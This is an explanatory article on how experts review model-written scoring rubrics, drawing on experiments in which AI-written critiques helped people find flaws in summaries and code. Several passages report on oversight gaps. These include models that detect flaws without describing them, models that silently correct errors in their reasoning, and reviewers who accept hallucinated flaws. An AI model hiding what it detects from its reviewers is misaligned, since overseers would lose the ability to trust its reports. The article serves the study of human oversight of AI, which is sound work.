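# What experiments with AI-written critiques imply for expert review of model-written rubrics

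## What does an expert approve when signing off a model-written rubric?

In AI development, a rubric is a list of weighted criteria written to score answers to one task. The idea comes from education, where teachers mark essays against such lists. AI developers use rubrics because much of what people ask of a language model (medical advice, a legal memo, a slide deck) has no single right answer that a program could check. A criterion is usually a requirement that an answer either meets or fails. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of the field by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), describes this form as a question of "whether" and not "how much".

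Developers use rubric scores to compare models and, increasingly, as the reward for training them. Writing good rubrics takes specialist knowledge, and specialists are expensive, so many teams have a language model draft the rubric and a doctor, lawyer or other expert review it. The sign-off is the expert's approval, along with any deletions, edits and additions they make.

### A rubric and its score

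Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I take warfarin. I fell off a ladder yesterday and my back hurts. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a drug that slows blood clotting. The table shows an invented example of a draft rubric a model might write for this question, and the marks for one answer.

| Criterion | Weight (w) | Met? (s) | w·s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against taking ibuprofen with warfarin | 5 | 1 | 5 |
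| Explains that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that call for urgent care | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Tells the reader to check with a doctor or pharmacist | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Names the enzyme that ibuprofen blocks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | | 14 |

The usual reward formula is

R = Σ w·s / Σ w

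where s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. This answer gets 14/20, or 0.70. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used this formula to train models on medical and science questions. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between a rubric with seven criteria and one with twenty.

Rubrics that also list mistakes, such as telling the reader to stop taking warfarin, can be scored in several ways. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) allows a mistake to carry a negative weight and leaves that weight out of the divisor. With a weight of −5, an answer that makes the mistake falls from 14/20 to 9/20. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoiding the mistake, so an answer that avoids it gets 19/25 and one that makes it gets 14/25. Gunjal and colleagues reword the mistake as a requirement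 ("avoids misinformation") and keep every weight positive.

In all of these, the sum covers only the listed criteria, which is a problem for the draft above. A clinician would probably want to know whether the person hit their head, because even a minor blow can cause bleeding inside the skull in someone taking warfarin. No criterion mentions this, so an answer could ignore the possibility and still score 1.0. A criterion that the task needs but the rubric lacks is an omission. The enzyme item has the opposite fault and is a spurious criterion. The person asking has no use for the name of an enzyme, yet an answer that leaves it out loses a tenth of the available score.

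Gunjal and colleagues also gave a model the whole list and asked for one overall rating, and this method did best in their tests. A model rating this way might mark an answer down for something unlisted, though nothing in the list would prompt it to.

### From draft to training

The experiments in *Rubrics as Rewards* used model-written rubrics to train a model without any expert review. The researchers collected about 40,000 questions with reference answers and had two OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The policy (the model being trained) then wrote 16 answers to each question. A judge model decided which criteria each answer met, and a formula converted its verdicts into rewards. The training algorithm made the policy more likely to produce answers like those that had scored well, and the process repeated with the next batch.

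Teams that have experts sign off on a rubric do so after it is drafted and before the judge model uses it. After that, the work can run without people. Someone who reads the policy's answers later may still notice a problem, but the judge model is unlikely to detect it. In Tkachenko and colleagues' pipeline, the judge receives the answer and a single criterion but not the task, so it cannot detect that the rubric is missing criteria. Some companies keep people involved for longer. Gold (2026), in *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, describes specialists at Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, who write rubrics after consulting colleagues and then grade the answers themselves.

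Experts can also contribute before the rubric is drafted, by writing a reference answer for the drafting model to work from. This seems to matter quite a lot. In one of Gunjal and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained on model-written rubrics scored 35.9% on a medical test when the drafting model was given reference answers and 32.0% when it was not.

The reason to have models draft rubrics is mostly cost. Mercor's AI-training jobs pay $105 an hour on average, and up to $350 for psychiatry, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. For HealthBench, a test made of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote all 48,562 criteria themselves. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had 20 clinicians write rubrics for AI-written medical notes and estimated that model-written rubrics cost about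 a thousandth as much. Tkachenko and colleagues, whose method is meant to produce better drafts automatically, still recommend that experts always review the result. They expect reviewing a draft to save an enormous amount of time compared with writing a rubric from scratch.

### What reviewers can do to a draft

"Expert-reviewed" covers some very different jobs. In the most restricted, the expert votes on items. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well chatbots interview patients, using more than 60,000 criteria across 5,200 invented cases. Most of the criteria are questions that a competent doctor would ask. Language models propose them, and three experts independently vote to keep or delete each one and can add written comments. A criterion is kept if it gets at least two "keep" votes. The team merges duplicates and revises the kept criteria in line with the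 comments.

This voting can remove a bad criterion, but it cannot make the list more complete, because a missing criterion has no entry to vote on. An expert could mention a gap in a comment on a neighbouring item, but the comments that Gong and colleagues describe are about the item's own wording, scope and edge cases. Earlier in the process, one model scores each set of candidates for completeness, and another verifies that the set includes the warning signs that clinical guidelines require. So the experts mainly filter a list that models have already checked for completeness.

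*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) gives reviewers more options, but adding a criterion is still not one of them. They can keep, modify, split, merge or delete a criterion that a model has flagged. Experts wrote these rubrics, though, so any missing criterion would be one the experts themselves left out.

*Xpertbench* (2026), a set of 1,346 professional tasks from ByteDance's Seed group, gives the expert much more freedom. The person who contributes a task also supplies a reference answer. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts a rubric from the task and answer, and the contributor or another expert develops the draft into usually 15 to 40 detailed criteria. The expert labels each one essential, important or optional and gives it a weight from 1 to 10. The expert is also free to add criteria, and someone who has already written a good answer is well placed to see what the draft left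 out.

A second expert in the same field then reviews the result, checking each existing criterion for factual validity, clarity, weight and whether it tests only one thing. Senior experts also spot-check about 30% of tasks for consistency, fit with the task and ease of evaluation. The spot-checks could reveal an omission, but neither check explicitly includes looking for missing criteria.

The reviewers in *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested the rubrics by trying them out. The benchmark has 120 PowerPoint tasks, and many of the criteria are short programs that inspect the finished file. Six annotators first revised the models' drafts, more than 81% of which needed fixing, then exchanged rubrics and reviewed each other's work. They were told to simulate different degrees of completion and check whether the scores were right.

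In one of those fixes, an annotator added two missing checks to the draft rubric. The task was to put a slide into a three-column layout, rearrange its content to fit, and use the new column to explain the difference between two forms of an eye condition. The draft checked that the layout had changed, but not that the content had moved or that the new column explained anything. Scoring a half-finished slide is a quick way to find this kind of gap, because the slide will score far higher than it should.

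The method is slow, taking about 75 minutes a rubric, or 150 hours in total, even with a draft to start from. It also misses faults. The team found more of them in rubrics that two people had already checked when they later scored trial solutions for 30 of the tasks.

Shah and colleagues also test rubrics on real outputs, but more formally. Clinicians could start from an empty or pre-filled rubric, and they picked the best and worst of several AI-written notes. A rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score over three scoring runs was above the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. This is a demanding test of whether a rubric ranks notes as its author would, but it cannot reveal a requirement that both notes fail.

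As their developers describe them, MedDialogRubrics, XpertBench and PPT-EVAL do not include a direct question to the reviewer about what is missing, though such a question is not difficult to ask. In *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026), a second clinician reviewed each rubric for missing criteria, weights and clinical soundness, although clinicians had written those rubrics without a model draft. *APTER* (2026) describes a training method in which experts study cases where they disagree with the judge model and can propose additions to the underlying framework of criteria. That framework stays fixed during a training run, so an addition helps only the next run.

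Tkachenko and colleagues use models to find criteria missing from a draft rubric. One model writes an answer designed to satisfy every criterion in the draft. Another, which sees only the task and that answer, lists what a good answer would still need. The relevant gaps become new criteria.

### Amplification and certification

Suppose several clinicians studied the ladder question at length and agreed that it needs eight criteria. The draft includes five of them. The other three are that the response asks about a blow to the head, asks about numbness or trouble urinating (possible signs of nerve damage), and warns that several days of regular paracetamol can strengthen warfarin's effect.

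Recall is the share of needed criteria that a rubric includes, so the draft's recall is 5/8, or 0.63. Precision is the share of listed criteria that are valid. The draft's precision is 5/6, or 0.83, because the enzyme criterion is invalid. Suppose also that a doctor writing a rubric alone would have thought of six of the eight needed criteria, including the head injury and the nerve damage. Her unassisted recall is 6/8, or 0.75.

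If she then reviews the draft, she might delete the enzyme item and add the two criteria she would have thought of anyway. The rubric would then cover seven of the eight, a recall of 0.88. This is amplification, because the result is better than both the draft and her unassisted work. Her add rate, the share of the draft's omissions that she fills, would be two out of three. Her edits would also affect training. If each new criterion has a weight of 5, the answer that scored 0.70 under the draft would now score 14/28, or 0.50.

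Or she might delete the enzyme item, improve some wording and approve the rest. Precision rises to 1, which is an improvement because the policy no longer earns reward for naming enzymes. Recall stays at 0.63 and the add rate is zero. This is certification, in which a doctor approves a rubric that covers little more than the draft did. The rubric also covers less than one she would have written from scratch. In a middle case, she adds one criterion and the rubric covers six out of eight, which is more than the draft covered but only as many as she could have covered alone.

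These cases are hard for an outsider to tell apart, because nobody normally has the agreed list of eight and each finished rubric could honestly be described as expert-reviewed. The description can also omit the model's involvement. Chen and colleagues' survey lists XpertBench under human expert construction, although Claude or Gemini wrote the first drafts of its rubrics.

The value of sign-off for oversight depends on how often the expert adds criteria the model missed, as in the first case, and how often the expert mostly confirms the model's own criteria, as in the second. Some of the most careful evidence comes from experiments on a related problem, in which people looked for flaws in summaries and computer code. Some worked unassisted, and some had comments from a critic model, a language model that reads a task and an answer and describes possible flaws in the answer.

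## Did model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

A team at OpenAI trained a model to find flaws in summaries, and its critiques generally helped human reviewers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reported that assisted reviewers listed about 50% more flaws than unassisted ones. When someone had deliberately planted a flaw, assisted reviewers found it 45% of the time and unassisted reviewers 27%. The GPT-3-style models are long out of date, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers knew of a flaw that a good review should find, which is unusual.

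### How the experiment worked

The task was topic-based summarisation, which means answering a question by summarising what a text says about one topic, such as a character in a story or the duties of a government department. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. In one example, a summary described a story as set in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom is in a video game.

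OpenAI trained the critic model to imitate thousands of critiques like this one, written by its labelers, who were contractors paid by the hour. It also trained the same model to write summaries and to predict whether a labeler would find any flaw in a summary and whether a labeler would find a particular critique helpful.

The team chose longer texts than those used in training so that model-written critiques would have a larger effect. For each question, the model wrote one answer and a labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Six other labelers, who had not seen the text before, then reviewed the answers. Two of them reviewed each answer, one with critiques and one without.

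Assisted labelers saw up to eight model-written critiques, with duplicates removed, sorted by how helpful the model predicted they would be. They could copy critiques into their own lists and edit them. All labelers had to list as many different flaws as possible, grade the severity of each and rate the answer from 1 to 7. They had no time limit. They were told to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time, but to read only as much of the text as they needed, so unassisted labelers may not have read all of it.

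### How much help the critiques gave

Assisted labelers listed more flaws in all three kinds of answer. On model-written answers, they found something wrong 78% of the time, compared with 54% for unassisted labelers, and gave an average rating of 4.9 rather than 5.6. The largest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, but assisted labelers also listed more major and critical flaws, and somewhat more inaccuracies.

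A longer list could just mean that reviewers were accepting bad suggestions. To check, the team went back to the people who had written the misleading answers. Each writer had described the planted flaw (usually there was only one) and now judged whether the reviewers had found it and whether their other critiques were valid.

| Reviews of misleading answers | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
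| Planted flaw found | 27 ± 5% | 45 ± 5% |
| Valid critiques per answer | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 0.96 ± 0.09 |
| Valid and novel critiques per answer | 0.18 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.06 |
| Share of critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Invalid critiques per answer (derived below) | about 0.23 | about 0.39 |

The margins are one standard deviation on each side, about half the width of the usual 95% interval. For the planted flaws, the gain is 18 percentage points, with a combined error of about 7 (the square root of 5² + 5²). Chance would rarely produce a gain about two and a half times its error, but the size of the gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 32 points. The gain in valid critiques is about three times its error.

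The gain in novel critiques is much less convincing. These are apparently critiques that identify flaws the answer's author had not listed. The gain is 0.06 with an error of about 0.08, so the data are consistent with a modest improvement, no change or a slight decline. All of these calculations treat the two groups as independent, but both groups reviewed the same answers, so a paired comparison might be a little more precise.

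Labelers found 27% of the planted flaws without critiques and 45% with them, so they still missed more than half even with help. That is an improvement of two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives it as 50%. OpenAI's short announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), gives the 27% and 45% figures instead.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had previously worked with the team, discussed the results in a forum post, *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. He considered the test with planted flaws the cleanest in the paper. Overall, he thought the help was "a little bit" useful and the work was promising, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work in practice.

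### Did assisted labelers accept more false flaws?

Assisted labelers accepted more false flaws in total because they wrote longer lists, while precision fell only from 73% to 71%. The common summary that help did not make reviewers accept more false flaws is therefore true only of the proportion.

Saunders and colleagues do not give the number of invalid critiques, but it can be estimated from their other figures. If unassisted labelers' 0.62 valid critiques per answer were 73% of their total, they listed about 0.85 critiques per answer, of which 0.23 were invalid. If assisted labelers' 0.96 valid critiques were 71% of their total, they listed about 1.35, of which 0.39 were invalid. With assistance, valid critiques rose by about 55% and invalid ones by about 70%.

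This assumes that the percentages and the counts cover the same critiques, but they may not. The team treated the planted flaws as valid without asking anyone to judge them, so the percentages might cover only the other critiques. In that case, invalid critiques would have risen from about 0.13 to 0.21 per answer, still an increase of around 60%. The paper gives no margins of error for the percentages, so it is hard to know how precise either estimate is.

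An invalid critique is roughly what later work calls a hallucinated flaw, meaning a flaw that the critique reports but the answer does not have. Unassisted labelers also wrote some invalid critiques, so the model was not the only source. Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied, perhaps because most needed no editing or because labelers did not check them very carefully.

Experiments in which the right answer is known can measure this more directly. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people received different kinds of help while checking factual claims that an AI system was unsure about. Some kinds helped people most when the system was right but misled them most when it was wrong, so there was no overall gain. Showing people only the evidence the system had found, alongside its search results, worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the system was right and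 did not measurably change when it was wrong.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI-assisted review of default judgments, which are court rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes, but accepted some in cases that unassisted reviewers had judged correctly. They gained more from accepting good advice than they lost from accepting these mistakes.

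Saunders and colleagues also had the model support its critiques with quotations. With the quotations, labelers found no more flaws but saved a little under a minute. The researchers did not report whether the quotations helped labelers reject bad critiques, though the later fact-checking result suggests they might have.

### How much did assisted labelers find themselves?

A chart in the paper counts the critiques labelers copied from the model separately from the ones they wrote themselves. Assisted labelers copied about as many critiques as unassisted labelers wrote in total, and their lists were about 50% longer. So for every ten critiques an unassisted labeler wrote, an assisted one listed about fifteen, of which ten came from the model and five were the labeler's own. By this rough estimate, assisted labelers wrote about half as many critiques themselves as unassisted labelers did.

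Some of this drop is probably harmless, since labelers have no reason to write out a flaw the model has already described. But they might also have stopped looking sooner because they already had a decent list of flaws. Separating these explanations would require comparing which flaws each labeler found in the same answer, rather than just the totals.

The paper prints ten randomly chosen questions, which allow a very small comparison of assisted and unassisted labelers. One summary described the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and Ministry of Internal Affairs. The deliberately misleading version said the ministry was responsible for preventing crimes by judges, which the text does not say. The unassisted labeler missed this error but noticed that the summary left out other duties of both bodies. The assisted labeler reported the error by copying a critique, but did not mention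 the missing duties or any other flaw.

The two labelers were different people, so the assisted labeler might have missed those duties anyway. The team also drew the ten questions only from cases where every assisted labeler had used at least one model critique. Still, the example shows how a review can find a more serious flaw but become less complete.

Two of the other examples involve planted omissions. A summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's work originally ended with a sentence about the Treasury having almost 50 responsibilities. The misleading version omitted that sentence, and neither labeler noticed. The unassisted labeler complained about an irrelevant staffing figure, and the assisted one copied a critique about the customs division. In the other example, a summary of things forbidden under Jewish law left out that a convert had uncovered hair and wore trousers, the violations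 at the centre of the article. The assisted labeler copied a critique that mentioned both, while the unassisted one commented only vaguely on missing details "such as hair".

In an earlier run of the experiment, labelers listed 0.74 critiques per answer with no help, 1.06 when they saw four model critiques and 1.31 when they saw eight. They took about six minutes on average in each case. Unassisted labelers were stopping well before they ran out of critiques to make. Reading suggestions also takes time, so assisted labelers probably spent less of those six minutes looking for flaws themselves.

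The experiment also cannot show whether there was amplification. The assisted labelers did better than the unassisted ones, but the team did not report how many planted flaws the eight critiques covered on their own. In a separate test, labelers rated the model's critiques as helpful less often than human-written ones, but eight weaker critiques could still cover more flaws than one person's list. The labelers might therefore have added a lot to the model's work or very little. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, compared people, a critic model and the two together on computer code.

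### Reasons for caution

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that they had no firm standard for what counts as a flaw. Labelers agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful, and about as often on which of two answers was better. Assisted labelers listed some critiques that were unimportant or nit-picky. The people who wrote the misleading answers were well placed to recognise the flaws they had planted, but whether some other detail belongs in a summary is often a matter of taste.

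The task was also easy, taking labelers at most about ten minutes, and the researchers warn that the results might not hold on a harder one. Yet unassisted labelers missed 73% of the planted flaws. Since they could understand the texts well, this looks more like incomplete reading or lapses of attention than a lack of ability. A critic model can help with that by pointing to something the labeler can easily check. It is less clear that the model would help a reviewer who did not understand the subject.

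The critic's training is another reason to expect this kind of help. The model learned from critiques written by the same pool of labelers, and the researchers thought it unlikely to produce a critique that no labeler would have written. They describe the experiment as using models to make labelers more careful. The critiques were something like a second look from a colleague, and there is little sign that the model could find flaws that none of the labelers could.

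Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Before settling on the main experiment, the team had labelers choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with those of a panel of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Model-written critiques seemed to help slightly, but the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. The team dropped this approach because it needed much more labeling. Christiano thought a test of this general kind, with careful readers judging the results, would in some sense be the clearest evaluation. He also found the main experiment's comparison of reviewing times unsatisfying.

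### Flaws the model can detect but does not describe

A critique can help a reviewer only with the flaws it mentions. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked whether their model could tell that an answer was flawed without being able to explain why. They called the difference between the model's ability to detect flaws and its ability to explain them the discriminator-critique gap. As a discriminator, the model predicts the probability that a labeler would find any flaw in an answer, but gives no explanation.

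To compare the two abilities, the researchers had the model write two answers to the same question and chose between them in two ways. In one, they kept the answer that the discriminator rated less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how valid and serious each critique was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious problem. They then compared the quality of the answers each method chose. The gap in quality is positive if the discriminator's choices are better, which would mean that the model's yes-or-no prediction contains information that its critiques leave out.

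For summaries, the models were better at discriminating between answers than at critiquing them. Both abilities improved with scale, but the gap stayed about the same size from the weakest of the five models to the strongest. People chose better when they saw eight critiques of each answer and judged it by the most severe valid one than when they saw a single critique, though apparently still not as well as the discriminator. The discriminator was also better at telling honest answers from misleading ones than a score based on the model's most promising critique, however many critiques the model wrote.

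In artificial tasks with a definite right answer, the gap was positive for a logic puzzle but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The method favored critiques in these tasks, because a program with access to the right answer threw out invalid ones.

A positive gap does not necessarily mean that the model noticed specific flaws and left them unreported. The researchers point out that a discriminator might recognise the style of a labeler who tends to write poor summaries, and mark an answer down without locating any flaw in it. The measure can also miss flaws that critics find. McAleese and colleagues looked at the buggy programs on which their discriminator was most confidently wrong, and found that critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time. They concluded that a discriminator is not an adequate measure of everything a model can detect.

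Newer studies have found related gaps by examining models' internal activity. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained simple classifiers to pick out correct answers to factual questions from the internal states of three language models. The classifiers consistently outperformed methods that used only the models' output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a classifier could often predict from the first step of a model's reasoning whether the result would be correct, scoring 0.787 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model still went on to write several incorrect steps. Such a warning could prompt a reviewer to check more carefully, but it wouldn't show where the error is.

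Models sometimes correct a mistake without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors into models' reasoning on school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1 models left the error uncorrected in their written reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. Silent correction almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. Qwen3-4B corrected the inserted errors openly much more often, so models differ a good deal in how often they mention errors.

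The result closest to critique writing comes from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), who asked 19 language models to choose the better of two responses and give five reasons. They then measured how many of the human experts' reasons each model covered. Even the best models covered only about 40%. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose correctly about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the human reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, both models correctly preferred the same set of advertising slogans. The human expert and o3 noticed that the other set left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the use of emoji.

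Some of the shortfall comes from the test itself. The experts gave between three and seven reasons, so a list of five could not always cover them all. The model might also have missed a flaw rather than detected it and left it out. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the model's list must find any flaw it omits unaided, and in the summary experiment assisted labelers wrote only about half as many critiques of their own.

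## Did they help people find bugs in code, and how many false alarms came with them?

In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison on code, and also scored the critic model working alone. People who reviewed code with the critic's comments wrote more thorough critiques than people who reviewed without them. Their critiques were no more thorough than the critic's own, but they reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic did. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 and is now far behind the best models.

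### How the experiment worked

CriticGPT read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then commented on passages it quoted from the answer. In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out a real security hole, since a folder with a similar name would pass the same check. CriticGPT also complained that the function could open files only for reading, but this matters much less than its comment implied.

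The team used two sets of bugs. Contractors planted the first set by editing ChatGPT's answers, then described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They also ran a critic model on the edited code and aimed for bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts. The second set consisted of ChatGPT's own mistakes. These were more typical of real work, but the set included only mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed and marked down. The planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe.

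The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per answer. They could run the code and look things up. Assisted reviewers got a review form already filled in with CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, delete, edit or add to.

Other contractors then judged the critiques, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the known bug and rated whether each critique included that bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained a hallucinated flaw or a nitpick (a complaint too minor to be useful). They also gave an overall rating.

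### What the critic and the reviewers each contributed

CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than unassisted contractors did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when prompted to write a critique. For these bugs, judges preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The preference was weaker for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

| Comparison on ChatGPT's own mistakes | Preferred | Approximate 95% interval (derived) |
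|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 62.8% | 58–67% |
| Person with CriticGPT over an unassisted person | 60.4% | 56–65% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 57–69% |

The paper gives 69% intervals, which are about half as wide as 95% intervals. Even with 95% intervals, both CriticGPT and the assisted reviewers clearly beat unassisted people. The results don't show that adding a person made critiques better overall than CriticGPT's own. The 2.4-point difference favors the model and is well within the error.

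OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT outperformed those without help 60% of the time. This is a preference rate, so 50% would mean no difference, and 60% does not mean that assisted reviewers found 60% more bugs. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, and random disagreement pulls a preference rate towards 50%, so the real advantage may be somewhat larger than the number suggests.

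The paper's charts of the separate ratings don't print exact values, but the order is clear. Unassisted people wrote the least comprehensive critiques, while assisted reviewers and CriticGPT were about level. Unassisted people also had the fewest hallucinated flaws and nitpicks, followed by assisted reviewers, CriticGPT and ChatGPT. Pairing reviewers with CriticGPT therefore gave better recall than people alone and better precision than CriticGPT alone.

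This fits how reviewers used the form. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, edited them less often, and seldom added their own. Reviewers may still have found something new despite the equal thoroughness, because a reviewer who deletes one correct comment and adds a different correct one leaves the total unchanged. The researchers do not report how many of the deleted comments were correct.

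The researchers thought unassisted contractors did so badly, even with 50 minutes per answer, mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. They ranked missing knowledge second, for example of a particular Python library, and the difficulty of the bugs third. A reviewer who does not know a library will also find it hard to reject an invented bug in code that uses it. The judges came from the same pool and might have had the same trouble when no reference description covered the problem. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely outperform their models, so the result applies to typical paid contractors and not necessarily to the best experts.

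### Trading missed bugs against false alarms

A longer list of comments usually catches more bugs and contains more mistakes. Suppose a program has four bugs. One critic makes two comments, both correct, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5. Another makes eight comments, three of which identify real bugs, so its recall is higher, at 0.75, but its precision is 0.38. McAleese and colleagues found throughout their project that models that invented more bugs were also more likely to catch the real ones.

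They built a search procedure that let them choose how bold the critic should be. It made CriticGPT quote passages from the answer and comment on them, sampled 28 times per answer, and kept the critique with the highest score:

score = r + λn

Each critique's score is r + λn, where r is a reward model's prediction of how highly a person would rate the critique, n is the number of passages it quotes, and λ is a number the team sets. Suppose a short critique has r = 2.0 and quotes two passages, while a long one has r = 1.4 and quotes five. The short critique wins by 2.0 to 1.4 when λ is 0, but the long one wins by 2.9 to 2.6 when λ is 0.3. The team could therefore get longer, more thorough critiques by raising λ, without retraining the model. At the standard setting, CriticGPT quoted about four passages per critique.

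Assisted reviewers wrote critiques with fewer hallucinated flaws and nitpicks than equally thorough critiques from the model using this search alone. This is the paper's best evidence that human involvement improved the critiques.

How readily the critic should flag possible bugs is harder to determine. A missed bug can leave a bad answer with a good rating, and a hallucinated one can lead someone to mark down a good answer. OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems. To find the best balance, the team would have had to collect data and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

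If the reviewer mainly helps by deleting false alarms, a second model might be able to do some of that work. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) used language models to screen warnings from conventional bug-finding software at a company. The best method judged 93–94% of warnings correctly, and the models' explanations cut the time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. But screening could not find bugs that the original software had missed.

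### The re-review of "flawless" answers

In the CriticGPT paper, the model critiqued a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time.

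The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, while the 6% apparently covers "flawless" answers in general, so the two figures don't show that the critique made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. Suppose CriticGPT had flagged 250 answers out of 1,000. Marking down 24% of them would mean 60 answers, which is 6% of the full thousand. CriticGPT would then have been good at choosing which answers to recheck, but people would have found no more bad answers than if they had rechecked all 1,000 without it. The paper does not give the share of answers that CriticGPT flagged, so we don't know how much of the gap comes from this selection.

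Some of the 24% may also be mistakes, because the reviewers could see the critique and nobody then checked whether the problems they accepted were real. A fairer test would take only flagged answers, show the critique to half of the reviewers, and have someone else verify every problem. Still, the result shows that approval by one paid reviewer was not a reliable sign that an answer was free of serious faults. The replication without critiques would be enough to show that.

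### Choosing the correct program

All of these results depend on people's opinions of critiques. McAleese and colleagues also ran experiments in which people's verdicts could be checked against automatic tests. They took difficult programming-competition problems and paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program without running the code, either with one critique of each program or with none.

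The critiques made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic could not find the bugs. ChatGPT had needed a great many attempts to solve such hard problems, while the critic had one attempt at each critique. The test was also harder than the main experiment, and it used an early, weaker critic without the search procedure. Still, the result matches the work on summaries, where model-written critiques also gave no clear gain when people chose between two answers.

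### Later experiments with people and critics

AI critics have become much better at finding bugs since 2024, but few controlled experiments have tested people using them. The one closest to the CriticGPT experiment also used GPT-4. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers with an average of about 11 years' programming experience reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted 48 problems, from duplicated code to errors in logic. The developers started without a review in a third of the 72 reviews, and with a GPT-4 review they could edit in another third. In the rest, they received a review that the researchers had written but presented as automatic, and that listed every planted problem.

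| Average per review | No draft | GPT-4 draft | Complete draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added (derived) | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |

Developers with the GPT-4 draft wrote longer reviews but found no more of the planted problems. The draft already contained 42% of those problems on average, so the developers seem to have added very few. They also listed about 40% fewer issues of their own than developers who started from nothing, almost as large a drop as in the summary experiment. The extra issues from GPT-4 tended to be minor. In one program, it missed that a function for hexadecimal (base 16) numbers was using base 8.

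The estimated effect of the GPT-4 draft on the odds of finding a planted problem was almost exactly zero. But the experiment was small, and the 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about double, so a moderate benefit or harm is still possible. Reviewing took about as long with a draft as without, and the developers were no more confident in the result.

The complete draft roughly simulates a much stronger critic. Developers kept nearly everything in it, so their final reviews contained nearly all the planted problems. They still added more than five other issues each. A better draft therefore led to a better review, but the improvement on the planted problems came entirely from the draft.

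Developers with the GPT-4 draft also looked at fewer places. As a group, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers without the draft. An AI-written critique may have similarly narrowed people's judgments in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), where four people rated a scientific paper with the same critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only four people, this could easily be chance.

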